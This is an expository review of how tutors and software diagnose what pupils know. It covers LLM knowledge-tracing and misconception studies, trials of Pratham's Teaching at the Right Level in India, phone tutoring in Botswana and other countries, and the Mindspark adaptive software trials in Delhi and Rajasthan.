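A tutoring conversation may have no tagged questions or fixed options, so a program has to work out what each reply shows. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) used GPT-4o to mark every relevant reply right or wrong and to list the skills from the American Common Core standards that the tutor's question required. They then trained a smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to estimate from the conversation so far whether the pupil had mastered each skill. They averaged these estimates to predict the chance that the pupil's next reply would be right.

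The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right reply a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. On 153 conversations between real pupils and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's language-model tutor, the trained model scored 66%. Bayesian knowledge tracing scored 53%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On a much larger set in which GPT-3.5 played the pupil, the trained model scored 77% and Bayesian knowledge tracing scored 64%.

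*Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) later added an estimate of how hard each of the tutor's questions was and combined it with the pupil's skill in a Rasch-type formula. This raised AUC by less than a point, to 65% on conversations with real Eedi pupils and 77% on simulated ones. The gap between real and simulated pupils stayed about as wide. Anyone who develops a tutor on simulated pupils is likely to overestimate how well it can judge what real pupils know.

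Part of the difficulty is a shortage of evidence. The Khanmigo conversations had only four or five marked replies each, and those 623 replies covered 164 skills. Pupils also asked questions, skipped to the final answer or requested another problem. Knowledge tracing on ordinary exercises can exceed 80% AUC, so a few well-chosen questions will probably reveal more about a pupil's level than conversation will. Both studies used a small language model, and a larger one might infer more from the same conversations.

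Giving a model more of a learner's history does not automatically improve its diagnosis of what the learner knows. The LongTutor benchmark gives a model 199 records of a learner's past work and asks it, among other things, to put the learner's current state of knowledge into one of four classes. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got 37.7% right, Gemini 3.7 Flash 45.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48.2%, where guessing would get 25%. *RegulaTutor* also introduces a system that finds the relevant records for the model. With it, Gemini answered many more factual questions about the history correctly, but its diagnostic accuracy fell to 37.6%. *OmniEdu*'s 27-billion-parameter model reached 54% after training that included examples from LongTutor.

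Few tutors do any of this. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of language-model tutoring, and only 20 had an explicit model of what the learner knew.

### Naming the misconception

Language models are much better at naming a misconception when the evidence is clean. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol mostly scored above 90% when given a programming question and the answer the misconception would produce.

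Scores are lower when the list of possible misconceptions is long or the pupil says little. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 220 examples from school mathematics, with a list of 55 misconceptions to choose from. The best model picked the right one 54.5% of the time, compared with less than 2% for random choice, but a tutor that acted on every diagnosis would still start from the wrong misconception nearly half the time. The models did best on procedural errors and worst on conceptual ones.

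Spotting a wrong answer was a separate skill from naming the misconception behind it. On data that mixed right and wrong answers, Mistral-7B was the best of the five models at spotting mistakes, yet it never named more than 25.5% of the misconceptions. Showing the models the whole dialogue instead of just the last reply made them mark more answers wrong without making them more accurate. The share of answers they marked wrong rose from 56% to 80%, while the share of right answers they recognised as right fell from 44% to 20%. A tutor with this bias would judge pupils to be further behind than they are.

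Mitton and colleagues used 922 real conversations in which human tutors had identified the misconception, covering 546 misconceptions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose from the complete list, it ranked the right one first less often than a keyword-matching program did. It did better when it first described the misconception in its own words, a search program found the nearest entries on the list, and it then ranked those entries. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model using this method did best overall. The poor result on the full list therefore probably reflects the difficulty of searching 546 labels more than difficulty understanding pupils.

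These scores can be no better than the labels behind them, and people often disagree about why a pupil went wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), two researchers classified 100 errors from real tutoring sessions as uncertainty, a mix-up with another problem, the wrong operation, a conceptual gap, a procedural slip, or impossible to tell. They disagreed on 29, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled their disagreements by discussion to produce a reference answer for each error.

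GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 scored between 0.52 and 0.60 against that reference, about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. A newer Gemini model at maximum reasoning effort did no better. But the three models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 against one another, because they made the same errors. Whatever the true cause, their most common mistake was to call it a conceptual gap. They judged the cause impossible to determine in only 9 or 10% of cases, compared with 21% in the reference. In one case the recording cut out before the pupil finished a division, and all three still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

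The sample was small and deliberately weighted towards hard cases, with only six procedural slips, so the exact rates will differ elsewhere. The shared bias still matters when a pupil's level is in doubt, because someone who understands division but miscounts needs practice, and a tutor that diagnoses a conceptual gap will send her back to material she already knows. Taking a majority vote across several models doesn't fix this, since the vote scored 0.57 against the reference, no better than the best single model.

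### Answers that mislead

Even a sound diagnostic method will misjudge a pupil whose answers don't reflect what she can do. A pupil who fails a word problem may be able to do the arithmetic but not read the question. ASER surveyors give the arithmetic test aloud for this reason. With a text-based tutor, every question is partly a reading test. The tutor can check whether reading is the obstacle by setting the same calculation in figures alone or by reading the problem aloud. If the pupil then succeeds, her level in mathematics is higher than her first answer suggested, and she needs help with reading.

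Copied answers make the estimate too high. With the values used earlier for slips, guesses and learning, three right answers in a row raise Bayesian knowledge tracing's estimate from 10% to 95%, even if the pupil got all three from a friend or a chatbot. Hints also inflate the estimate, though less. In the conversation about 7², the tutor told the pupil to multiply 7 by itself and asked for 7 × 7. Her answer of 49 shows that she knew her times tables, but not that she understood squaring. A tutor should give such answers less weight and set a fresh question without help before moving the pupil up.

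Many pupils also say very little. In that same conversation, the pupil's only other words were "help" and "ok", so almost everything the tutor knew about her misconception came from the option she had picked. Cohn and colleagues put replies such as "I don't know" in a separate category because they show that a pupil is stuck but not where. Asking a stuck pupil what she doesn't understand is unlikely to locate the problem, since she would need to know the topic to answer. An easier question she can attempt will usually reveal more.

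## Trials of teachers and volunteers who teach by level

Pratham uses the ASER test to survey children and also to decide what to teach them. It calls its teaching method Teaching at the Right Level. A teacher or volunteer tests the children in grades 3 to 5 one at a time and groups them by what they can do, so a grade 5 pupil who knows only letters joins the grade 3 pupils at the same level. The groups usually meet for an hour or two a day, and the children spend the rest of the day in their ordinary classes.

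Each group has its own activities. Children who are still learning letters might use letter cards and syllable charts, while those who can read a paragraph read stories and talk about them. Hwa and colleagues recommend giving a child who can read words but struggles with sentences a simple text with a few new words, and having a teacher help when she gets stuck. If the teacher instead reads a hard text aloud and the class repeats it, the child can join in without reading. The teacher retests the children every few weeks and moves those who have progressed to the next group.

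In Jehanabad, a district of Bihar in eastern India, teachers taught these groups in the afternoon session. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, the share of children who could read a grade 2 story rose from 16.4% to 53.5% in eight months. Children who used to leave after the midday meal also began to stay, so they got more schooling as well as easier lessons. Jehanabad had no comparison group. When 12 of Bihar's 38 districts later took up the method, the share of children who could read a story rose by 19.5 percentage points in those districts and 15.9 points in the others. This 3.6-point difference is much smaller than the gain in Jehanabad, and the 12 districts had volunteered.

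### Remedial tutors in two Indian cities

The first randomised trials, from 2001 to 2003, tested an earlier version that took weak pupils out of class. Pratham hired young women from the neighbourhood who had finished secondary school and gave them two weeks' training. Each tutor, or *balsakhi* ("the child's friend"), took 15 to 20 pupils who had fallen behind in grade 3 or 4 and taught them grade 1 and 2 reading and arithmetic. Each group met for two hours of the four-hour school day, in a hallway or playground if no classroom was free.

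In *Remedying Education*, Banerjee, Cole and colleagues (2007) studied the programme in Vadodara and Mumbai. In Vadodara, they randomly assigned half the schools a tutor for grade 3 and the other half a tutor for grade 4. This let them compare grade 3 pupils who had a tutor with grade 3 pupils who did not. The schools swapped grades the next year. The second year's results cover nearly 22,000 pupils in the two cities.

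Average scores rose by 0.14 SD in the first year and 0.28 SD in the second. These averages include every pupil in the grade, although most never worked with a tutor. In Vadodara in the second year, the weakest third gained 0.43 SD and the strongest third 0.22 SD. The weakest pupils were more than twice as likely to be sent to the tutor.

Banerjee and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on tutored pupils separately from the effect on classmates who stayed in class. Teachers would not say in advance which pupils they would send to the tutor, so the researchers predicted this from pupils' earlier scores. Gains were largest at the scores where pupils were most likely to be sent. Assuming that any benefit to classmates was the same at every score, the researchers estimated that tutored pupils gained about 0.6 SD, more than half of what a comparison pupil learned in a year. Their classmates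 gained 0.06 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The tutored pupils' classmates had a smaller class with fewer struggling pupils, but kept the same teacher and syllabus, and they learned little or nothing extra. A smaller class therefore seems unlikely to explain the tutored pupils' gains, although the data are compatible with a benefit to classmates of up to 0.19 SD. The tutored pupils also had a different teacher. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a tutor from the pupils' own community may have treated them better than teachers who looked down on poor or low-caste families.

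The reading results fit the explanation that tutors help less when pupils already know what is being taught. In Vadodara, 20.9% of grade 3 pupils had grade 1 language skills at the start, and the programme raised language scores by 0.25 SD in its second year. In Mumbai, where the same kind of tutor had the same training, 83.7% already had those skills and the gain was only 0.07 SD, which could be due to chance. In mathematics, most pupils in both cities lacked grade 1 skills, and the gains were similar, at 0.37 and 0.32 SD.

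Most of the gains faded. A year after the programme ended, the average advantage in Vadodara was 0.04 SD, again indistinguishable from zero, and the weakest third kept about 0.10 SD of their original 0.43 SD gain. Pupils may have forgotten what they learned, or the original gain may partly have reflected extra effort on the test. They had also returned to full-time lessons at their enrolled grade, where they may have had little chance to build on it. In Mumbai, pupils who had a tutor for two years gained 0.61 SD in mathematics, so the gains could accumulate while the teaching continued.

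### Moving the method into government schools

A programme that depends on outside tutors is hard to offer to every child, even at about $2.25 per pupil per year. Pratham therefore tried to get government teachers to use the method. Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues describe these attempts in *Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (2016) and *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (2017).

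Before turning to government teachers, Pratham tried village volunteers who held reading classes outside school hours in Jaunpur, a district of Uttar Pradesh. Children who attended learned a lot, but only about 8% of children did. In Bihar, giving government teachers training and materials during the school year had no clear effect, but scores rose when volunteers also taught the children. In Uttarakhand, even adding volunteers made no difference, because schools used them as ordinary teaching staff.

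Government teachers could use the method, however. In Bihar they raised scores in a summer camp only a month long. They had no syllabus to finish during the holidays, but during the school year they went back to the textbook. This is good evidence that the problem was how schools used teachers' time, though teachers also received extra pay for the camp.

The next two versions set aside time for teaching by level. In Haryana, schools added an hour to the day, regrouped pupils by level for that hour and had supervisors visit to check and help. Hindi scores rose by 0.15 SD. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's own staff and village volunteers ran "learning camps" in schools, in bursts of 10 or 20 days totaling about 50 days over the year. Scores rose by about 0.7 SD, one of the largest effects in any trial of primary schooling. Pratham's staff had the time and a single job to do, so the comparison with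 Haryana doesn't show how much of the difference came from who taught and how much from how intensive the teaching was.

Angrist and Meager's *Implementation Matters* (2023) pools earlier trials of teaching by level and attributes most of the variation in their results to whether teachers or volunteers delivered it and how many of the intended children received it. Children who received it gained 0.42 SD on average. An intention-to-treat effect near zero may therefore mean that hardly anyone taught by level, as happened in the Bihar and Uttarakhand schools. Hwa and colleagues add that successful programmes often coach teachers throughout instead of training them once.

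### Separating level from everything else

These programmes changed more than the level of the lessons. The camps in Uttar Pradesh also gave children new instructors, new materials and smaller groups, and the programme in Haryana added an hour of teaching. The trials show that these combinations can work, but an extra hour of good teaching at the wrong level might also have helped somewhat.

*Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2010) came much closer to isolating the effect of teaching by level. The study covered 121 Kenyan primary schools that had received money for an extra grade 1 teacher and could split their grade 1 class in two. The researchers had 61 schools divide pupils at random and 60 divide them into a stronger and a weaker half by earlier achievement, a practice known as tracking. Both groups of schools had the extra teacher,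 smaller classes and the same amount of school time. After 18 months, pupils in the tracked schools scored 0.14 SD higher on average. Both stronger and weaker pupils benefited, and the advantage remained a year after the programme ended.

Tracking also separates weak pupils from stronger classmates. This would be expected to hurt them, because in the schools that divided pupils at random, those who happened to get stronger classmates learned more. Duflo and colleagues tested this by comparing pupils just above and just below the middle of their grade. These pupils were nearly identical, but those just above the middle became the weakest in the upper class, and those just below became the strongest in the lower class. The two groups later scored about the same, and both did better than similar pupils in mixed classes.

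To see how this could happen, suppose that teachers aim at their strongest pupils and that learning follows the triangle from Pritchett and Beatty's model. Pupils' skills run evenly from 200 to 400, so the middle pupil is at 300. In a mixed class, the teacher aims at 400, so the middle pupil is 100 points away and gains 66 − 0.4 × 100 = 26 points. In the lower class, the teacher aims at 300 and the same pupil gains the full 66. In the upper class, the teacher again aims at 400 and she gains 26. Suppose also that stronger classmates add 20 points to her gain in the upper class and weaker ones take away 20 in the lower class. She then gains 46 points in either class, compared with 26 in a mixed class.

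The size of the classmate effect here was invented to produce a tie, but the pattern matches the Kenyan results. Classmates alone can't easily explain this pattern, since they would have pushed the two middle pupils' scores apart. Duflo and colleagues conclude that weaker pupils benefited because teachers could teach to their level. But teachers in tracked schools were also more often in class and teaching, perhaps because a more uniform class was easier to teach, so some of the gain may have come from this extra effort.

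The Kenyan schools split first-year pupils into only two groups, so the trial does not show how much more a teacher could achieve by finding each pupil's exact level, or what happens to older pupils who are several years behind. Critics of grouping by level also emphasise drawbacks of longer-term grouping that an 18-month test score may not capture.

### Tutoring by phone

The closest human counterpart to a remote one-to-one tutor is a person who phones a child at home. Young 1ove, an organisation in Botswana that had been running Teaching at the Right Level in schools, started phoning children when the schools closed in 2020. Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng (2020), in *School’s Out*, randomly divided 4,550 households with primary-age children into three equal groups. One group got a weekly text message with a few arithmetic problems, another got the texts and a weekly call, and the third got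 neither.

The caller asked the parent to fetch the child and put the phone on speaker, checked that the text had arrived, answered questions and gave the child a problem to practise. Calls usually lasted up to 20 minutes. About 45% of calls reached the child and caregiver together. In another 37%, the caller spoke only to the caregiver and explained how to help. After four months, the children whose households got calls were 0.12 standard deviations ahead in basic arithmetic. Texts alone had no significant effect on average.

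Young 1ove then helped organisations in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda to run similar programmes between December 2020 and July 2022, with almost 17,000 households in all. *Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical call. The tutor began with the operation the child was working on (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) and explained it in three or four steps. They did several problems together, and the call ended with one "checkpoint" question. If the child got it right, they moved to the next operation the following week. Otherwise they stayed on the same one.

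This rule relies on a single answer each week and only moves children up. A child who gets a subtraction question right by luck goes on to multiplication, and a tutor who followed the rule strictly would keep her there however many questions she then got wrong. Asking a second question before each promotion, or moving a child down after two wrong answers, would catch many of these errors.

Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues (2026) report in *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries* that calls and texts together raised arithmetic scores by 0.32 SD on average. The share of children who could divide rose by 13.5 percentage points from 14.6%. The share who could solve a fractions problem rose by 6.4 points, although the tutors hadn't taught fractions. Texts alone raised scores by 0.08 SD. The programme cost about $11 per child.

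The researchers also tested the children by phone, so parents could have helped. *Practical lessons for phone-based assessments of learning* reports that callers in earlier tests in Botswana asked parents to give the child privacy and said that nothing depended on the result. In the five countries, children had two minutes per problem and got credit only if they could explain their working. The test had only a few steps, which matched what the tutors taught, so it was good at detecting this programme's effects but would miss any loss in other subjects.

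Eight weekly calls of 20 minutes come to less than three hours of teaching, so a gain of 0.32 SD suggests that the calls set off other work at home, or that children in the comparison group were learning very little. Children in Uganda's comparison group were certainly learning very little, because schools there stayed closed for almost two years. The share of grade 4 children in that group who could divide fell from about 17% to 10%, while 48% of those who got calls could divide by the end. Calls had much smaller effects in some places where children had more schooling. In Nepal, calls from non-governmental organisations produced a gain of 0.13 of an operation, which was not statistically significant. Calls from government teachers produced a significant gain of 0.21, but the difference between the two arms could easily be chance.

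The gains were still present when Angrist and colleagues tested the children a few months after the calls stopped. It is unknown whether these gains outlasted those in Vadodara.

### Did targeting the calls matter?

Comparing households that received calls with those that didn't measures the combined effect of everything about the calls, including contact with an adult, time on arithmetic, encouragement to parents and teaching at the child's level. In Botswana, Angrist and colleagues also randomised whether problems were matched to the child's level. They tested some children in week four and used the results to choose those children's problems from week five. For example, a child who could add got subtraction problems, and a child who could multiply got division. The child's answer each week then determined whether they moved up. Other households received the same problems regardless of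 the child's level.

The table shows gains in SD relative to households that received no programme.

| Households | Four operations | Fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Texts or calls, targeted | 0.076 | 0.093 |
| Texts or calls, untargeted | 0.070 | 0.029 |
| Calls, targeted | 0.072 | 0.106 |
| Calls, untargeted | 0.168 | 0.045 |

Overall, targeting made no difference to the four operations but seemed to help with fractions and with place value, where the gains were 0.098 SD with targeting and 0.026 SD without. Among households that got calls, targeting appeared to worsen results on the four operations by about 0.10 SD. The reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.06 SD for the difference between targeted and untargeted calls, so this apparent harm could be chance, as could the apparent benefit for fractions.

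One possible explanation is that callers without test results could hear what a child found hard and adjust to it, sometimes better than the formal rule did. Angrist and colleagues also suggest that targeting may have led callers to move on to harder material while untargeted callers stayed with the basics. A text message can't adjust to the child, and untargeted texts had almost no effect. Targeted texts raised scores by about 0.08 SD on both the four operations and fractions, though these gains too are statistically weak.

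The trial compares basic teaching with and without a test result, so it is a poor test of what happens when a tutor teaches at the enrolled grade. The untargeted problems were also simple arithmetic, and would often have been fairly close to a child's level anyway.

The five-country results give some indirect support to targeting. Angrist and colleagues found that tutors taught 50.9% of children at the right level in Nepal and 81.5% in Uganda, the last trial to start. The calls had larger effects in countries where tutors targeted more accurately. But the comparison covers only five countries, and the two with the largest effects, Uganda and the Philippines, also had the longest school closures, so either accurate targeting or long closures could explain the pattern.

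The distribution of gains within the trials is more persuasive. Children gained about the same amount whichever arithmetic operation they had reached at the start. In the Kenyan textbook trial, by contrast, everyone received the same grade-level book and only the stronger pupils gained. Giving each child suitable material would explain the even gains, but attention from a friendly adult could also benefit everyone about equally.

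Tutoring calls do not always raise test scores. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that randomly assigned 4,399 primary pupils to weekly calls in mathematics and reading or to no calls. The calls lasted about 15 minutes and followed a script that reviewed that week's radio lessons. They had no effect on test scores in either subject, even though children and parents reported doing more educational activities.

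Angrist and colleagues attribute this result to the lack of targeting. That may be part of the explanation, but the programmes also differed in other ways. Teachers in Sierra Leone made only about half of the planned calls, and a third of the children assigned to receive calls never listened to the radio lessons. Crawfurd and colleagues also wondered whether schoolteachers were less effective callers than staff from non-governmental organisations. The later trials in Nepal and the Philippines make this unlikely, since government teachers there did at least as well.

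Crawfurd and colleagues also discuss two other trials. In Kenya, neither 5-minute check-ins nor 15-minute tutoring calls improved mathematics, and children who got calls spent less time on other studying. In Bangladesh, 30-minute calls from university students raised scores by 0.56 SD in mathematics and 0.66 SD in literacy. The programme put much of its effort into involving mothers, who spent 22 more minutes a day on their children's learning, or more than two and a half hours a week, about five times the length of the call.

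## Trials of software that places each learner by a diagnostic test

A teacher who teaches by level has to test every child, track the results and find work for several groups at once. Adaptive software can do this for each pupil. The best-studied example is Mindspark, the program whose diagnostic test supplied the grade levels for Rajasthan. Educational Initiatives, an Indian testing company, developed it over more than ten years.

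### How Mindspark works

When a pupil first logs in, Mindspark uses a diagnostic test to find the grade level at which she can answer most questions, and starts her there. It has over 45,000 questions, which the developers have matched to the grades of the official curriculum, along with videos, games and explanations. The exercises get harder when she answers correctly and easier when she answers wrongly, and after wrong answers the program may also send her to remedial exercises.

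The grade 8 girl who never understood fractions would therefore start at about grade 4. She would not see the linear equations her class is studying until she had worked up to them.

Mindspark also adapts to the kind of mistake a pupil makes. Its developers use millions of past answers to find common patterns of error, so two pupils at the same level can get different help. For example, two pupils who are bad at ordering decimals may need different explanations. One may think 0.25 is larger than 0.3 because 25 is larger than 3, while the other may think 0.35 is smaller than 0.2 because she believes longer decimals are always smaller.

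### After-school centres in Delhi

In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) tested Mindspark at after-school centres in poor neighbourhoods of Delhi. They recruited 619 pupils from government middle schools and gave about half of them, chosen by lottery, a voucher for free attendance. The sessions, described in an earlier version of the paper (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2016), ran for 90 minutes, six days a week. Pupils spent half of each session working alone on the software and the other half in a group of 12 to 15 with a teaching assistant, who mostly helped with homework and exam preparation.

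After four and a half months, the lottery winners were 0.37 SD ahead in mathematics and 0.23 SD ahead in Hindi. These are intention-to-treat effects, and the winners attended only 58% of the time on average. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 90 days of attendance would raise scores by 0.60 SD in mathematics and 0.39 SD in Hindi, but the estimate assumes gains keep growing in proportion to attendance.

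Weak and strong pupils gained about the same amount from the vouchers, but the gain was much larger for weak pupils relative to the progress they would have made without one. Among pupils who lost the lottery, the weakest third of each grade made no detectable progress during those months, although they were in school throughout.

The centres also gave pupils extra teaching time and a teaching assistant, so the software may not account for all the gains. But Muralidharan and colleagues point to a trial of after-school group tutoring that Berry and Mukherjee ran in Delhi at about the same time. It also served middle-school pupils and lasted longer, but had no effect on test scores. Extra time in a small group apparently did not raise scores by itself, so the software is the most likely cause of the gains.

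### School hours in Rajasthan

The Delhi pupils had all chosen to apply, and the centres cost about $180 per pupil per year. The later trial in Rajasthan tested whether the software would also work for whole classes in government schools, at lower cost and without lengthening the school day.

Each grade in the 40 Mindspark schools had six periods a week in a computer lab, three for mathematics and three for Hindi. That equalled about a quarter of the usual lessons in those subjects in grades 1 to 5, and up to half in grades 6 to 8. Schools made room by cutting ordinary mathematics and Hindi lessons and taking some time from other subjects. A local assistant kept the computers running and helped pupils log in, but did not teach. Where there were too few computers, two pupils with similar diagnostic scores shared one.

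After 18 months, the gain was 0.20 SD in Hindi and 0.22 SD in mathematics. In grades 6 to 8, the mathematics gain was 0.25 SD, as much as pupils in the comparison schools learned over the whole period.

Some of the gains might have come from extra time, since pupils in the Mindspark schools had about 25% more scheduled mathematics and Hindi in grades 6 to 8. To check, Muralidharan and Singh looked only at grades where the total time for a subject was no longer than in the paired comparison school. The gains in those grades were almost the same, at 0.21 SD in mathematics and 0.18 SD in Hindi. Pupils therefore seem to have learned more from an hour on the software than from an hour of ordinary lessons.

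As in Delhi, pupils at all starting levels gained similar amounts, but on different questions. Muralidharan and Singh ranked questions by how often comparison pupils in the same grade answered them correctly, then classed the top third as easy and the bottom third as hard. The table shows how many percentage points Mindspark added to pupils' scores on each type after 18 months.

| Questions | Weakest third of pupils | Strongest third of pupils |
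|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, easy | 6 | 2 |
| Mathematics, hard | 4 | 9 |
| Hindi, easy | 10 | 2 |
| Hindi, hard | 3 | 3 |

In mathematics, weak pupils improved more than strong ones on easy questions and less on hard ones, as one would expect if each pupil practised near her own level. The results for easy questions are weak evidence of this, because strong pupils already answered many of them correctly and had less room to improve. The results for hard questions are more convincing, because weak pupils had plenty of room to improve. In Hindi, weak and strong pupils improved equally on hard questions. Pupils were closer to their enrolled grade in Hindi, so placement may have mattered less there.

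### Why exam marks hardly moved

The software had much less effect on school exams, which cover the material for one grade, than on the researchers' tests, which included questions from many grades. In Delhi, exam marks rose in Hindi but not in mathematics. In Rajasthan, Muralidharan and Singh found no significant improvement in either subject on the grade 5 and grade 8 exams.

The favoured explanation is that pupils had not practised what the exams tested. In the second year, more than 97% of the mathematics questions that Mindspark gave grade 8 pupils were below their grade, and half were from grade 5 or below. For grade 5 pupils, more than 80% were below their grade. In Hindi, the share below grade level was about 65% in both grades.

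Learning lower-grade material should eventually help pupils with grade 8 work, but a grade-level exam may at first detect little of that learning. Under the Rasch model, if a pupil's skill rises from four units below a question's difficulty to three units below, her chance of answering correctly rises from 2% to 5%. If another pupil makes the same gain, from one unit below to level with the question, her chance rises from 27% to 50%, so only the second pupil will get a noticeably better mark.

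The exams also get harder each year. On Mindspark's own diagnostic test, pupils advanced by 1.7 grade levels in mathematics over the 18 months, or slightly more than one per school year. This was much faster than the usual pace in these schools, although pupils in the comparison schools did not take the test. But a pupil who starts four grades behind and advances one grade level a year will still be four grades behind at the exam.

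Lost lessons are another possible explanation. Teachers in the Rajasthan schools had less time for the textbook, and they reported covering it faster and spending less time on revision. In the Delhi trial, however, the centres opened after school, so pupils missed no lessons. Their mathematics marks still did not rise, so the level of the material could produce this result on its own. It could also explain why the Delhi pupils' marks improved in Hindi, where they were closer to their enrolled grade, and why marks improved among the strongest third of pupils, who practised material closer to that grade.

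In Rajasthan, the strongest pupils did no better on exams than the others. Lost lessons may be part of the reason, because these pupils had been learning the most from ordinary teaching.

Muralidharan and Singh consider it good news that exam results did not get clearly worse when pupils spent much less time on grade-level content, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss or a small gain. The share of grade 8 pupils who got at least a B in mathematics was 4 percentage points lower in Mindspark schools, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −15 to +7 points. Pupils who had scored 1 SD higher before the trial were 15 points more likely to get at least a B. If the software's 0.25 SD gain improved exam results at the same rate, it would have raised the share by about 4 points, which is too small for this trial to detect reliably.

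The exams may also have measured learning badly. Grade 8 pupils in the comparison schools averaged 89 out of 100 on the half-year mathematics exam, although the state's average grade 8 pupil performed at about grade 4 level on the diagnostic test. In grade 5, 63% got at least an A in mathematics. Muralidharan and Singh cite evidence that scores on teacher-administered tests were manipulated in several Indian states. If teachers in these schools marked generously, some improvement would not have shown up in the scores.

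In Rajasthan, Mindspark's effects on the researchers' tests were at around the 90th percentile among large education trials in low- and middle-income countries, but it showed no effect on exam marks. Teachers in the Mindspark schools seem to have noticed this difference. Nearly all of them found the software useful, and 88% thought that learning had improved substantially, but only 32% mentioned better exam performance.

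Exam marks can matter a great deal to a pupil even if they reflect little of what she has learned. Muralidharan and Singh left grades 9 and 10 out of the trial partly because exams in those grades have serious consequences and the software might have taken time from preparing for them.

### Time on the platform

Software records how long each pupil uses it, so it is easier to check whether a programme is running as planned than it was with Pratham's teacher-led classes. In the second year in Rajasthan, pupils averaged about 32 hours of Mindspark mathematics. Muralidharan and Singh compared classmates who had the same score a year earlier and found that each additional 10 hours was associated with a gain of 0.07 SD.

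At that rate, 32 hours should have been worth 0.22 SD. But when the researchers compared Mindspark schools with the other schools, they estimated that year's gain at only 0.14 SD. Keen pupils may have spent more time on the software and also learned more elsewhere. The comparison between classmates also leaves out what pupils lost by missing lessons, because the whole class missed them. Hours of use are a good way to spot a school where the programme is failing, but estimates based on them are probably too high for how much pupils would gain from more time.

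In the third year, to save money, the programme replaced the assistant in each school with one shared by three or four schools. Use fell by about half. The usage record let the implementers see this and work with schools to fix it, and by November use was back to the previous year's level. Over the full year, it was about 15% lower than the year before. The estimated gain in mathematics for the year fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain per 10 hours of use stayed the same, so the software apparently taught as well as before when pupils used it.

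Recorded hours alone don't show whether a pupil is working. Observers who visited the labs found 75% of pupils working actively and 11% guessing or clicking at random, and both groups would have been adding to their recorded time. A better measure would also count the questions a pupil answered after a plausible amount of thought.

The third-year results also showed that gains don't simply add up. After 30 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were 0.24 SD ahead in mathematics, compared with 0.22 SD after 18 months. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that 60 to 70% of an advantage in test scores lasts from one year to the next. If 65% of the earlier lead lasted, 0.14 SD would remain, and the third year's gain of 0.10 SD would bring the total to 0.24 SD. Pupils may need to keep using the software to keep their lead.

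Even so, the programme was much cheaper than the Delhi centres, costing about $39 per pupil per year in the first two years and $25 in the third. By the 2024–25 school year, Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools with more than 266,000 pupils.

### Testing placement on its own

Besides placing pupils by level, Mindspark gives them well-designed questions, immediate feedback, explanations and games, any of which could explain the gains. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed earlier trials and found that programs which let pupils practise grade-level content at their own pace typically raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and that programs which also personalised the material had the largest effects. This suggests that placement matters, but the programs differed in many other ways.

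De Barros and Ganimian, in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, tested placement directly by turning it off for some of the 1,528 pupils in their study, who were in grades 6 to 8 at 15 government "model" schools in Rajasthan. All the pupils used Mindspark for mathematics and took its diagnostic test. Half then got exercises at their diagnosed level, and the other half got only exercises for their enrolled grade. The researchers assigned pupils at random within each class, and neither pupils nor teachers knew who had which version.

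The comparison group's version could still adapt within the grade. A grade 6 pupil who struggled with fractions could slow down and get more grade 6 material on fractions, but never the grade 3 or 4 material she might have needed first. A patient, helpful tutor that assumes pupils are at the level of their enrolled grade does nearly the same thing. The phone trial in Botswana did not include this comparison.

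After nine months, pupils placed by level were 0.05 SD ahead on average (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.13 SD). The gain was 0.22 SD for pupils who started in the lowest-scoring quarter of their grade and 0.18 SD for those in the weaker half. For the stronger half, the difference was −0.05 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The average result is weak evidence of what placement could achieve with regular use, because pupils barely used the software. Half of them spent less than 329 minutes (about five and a half hours) on it over nine months. At the rate of gain in the larger Rajasthan trial, that much time on Mindspark would raise scores by only about 0.04 SD in total, so one of its features could hardly have produced a large average gain. De Barros and Ganimian report that the effect stayed close to zero even for pupils with very high use. But three quarters of pupils spent less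 than about 500 minutes on the software, so even heavy users may not have had much practice by the standards of the larger trial.

The result for weak pupils should be treated with caution. A gain of 0.22 SD is surprisingly large for so little practice, and the true effect may well be smaller. After de Barros and Ganimian corrected for the number of groups and outcomes they had tested, the result was significant only at the 10% level. However, they had planned the comparison by starting score before they saw the results. When they grouped pupils by Mindspark's diagnostic test instead of their own, the weakest pupils again seemed to gain most, but those results were no longer significant after the correction. Almost 30% of pupils also missed the final test, though the share was similar in both arms of the trial.

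It makes sense that placement would help weak pupils most. The average grade 6 pupil in these schools worked at grade 4 level, and some worked at grade 2 level. A pupil at grade 2 level probably gets very little from grade 6 exercises, while one at grade 5 level can still learn from them. The stronger half gained nothing measurable from easier material, although many of them were probably a grade or more behind. We would expect this if being slightly behind reduces learning only a little and being far behind reduces it a lot. A curve with a flatter top fits this pattern better than Pritchett and Beatty's triangle, but the pupils practised too little for the trial to establish the curve's shape.

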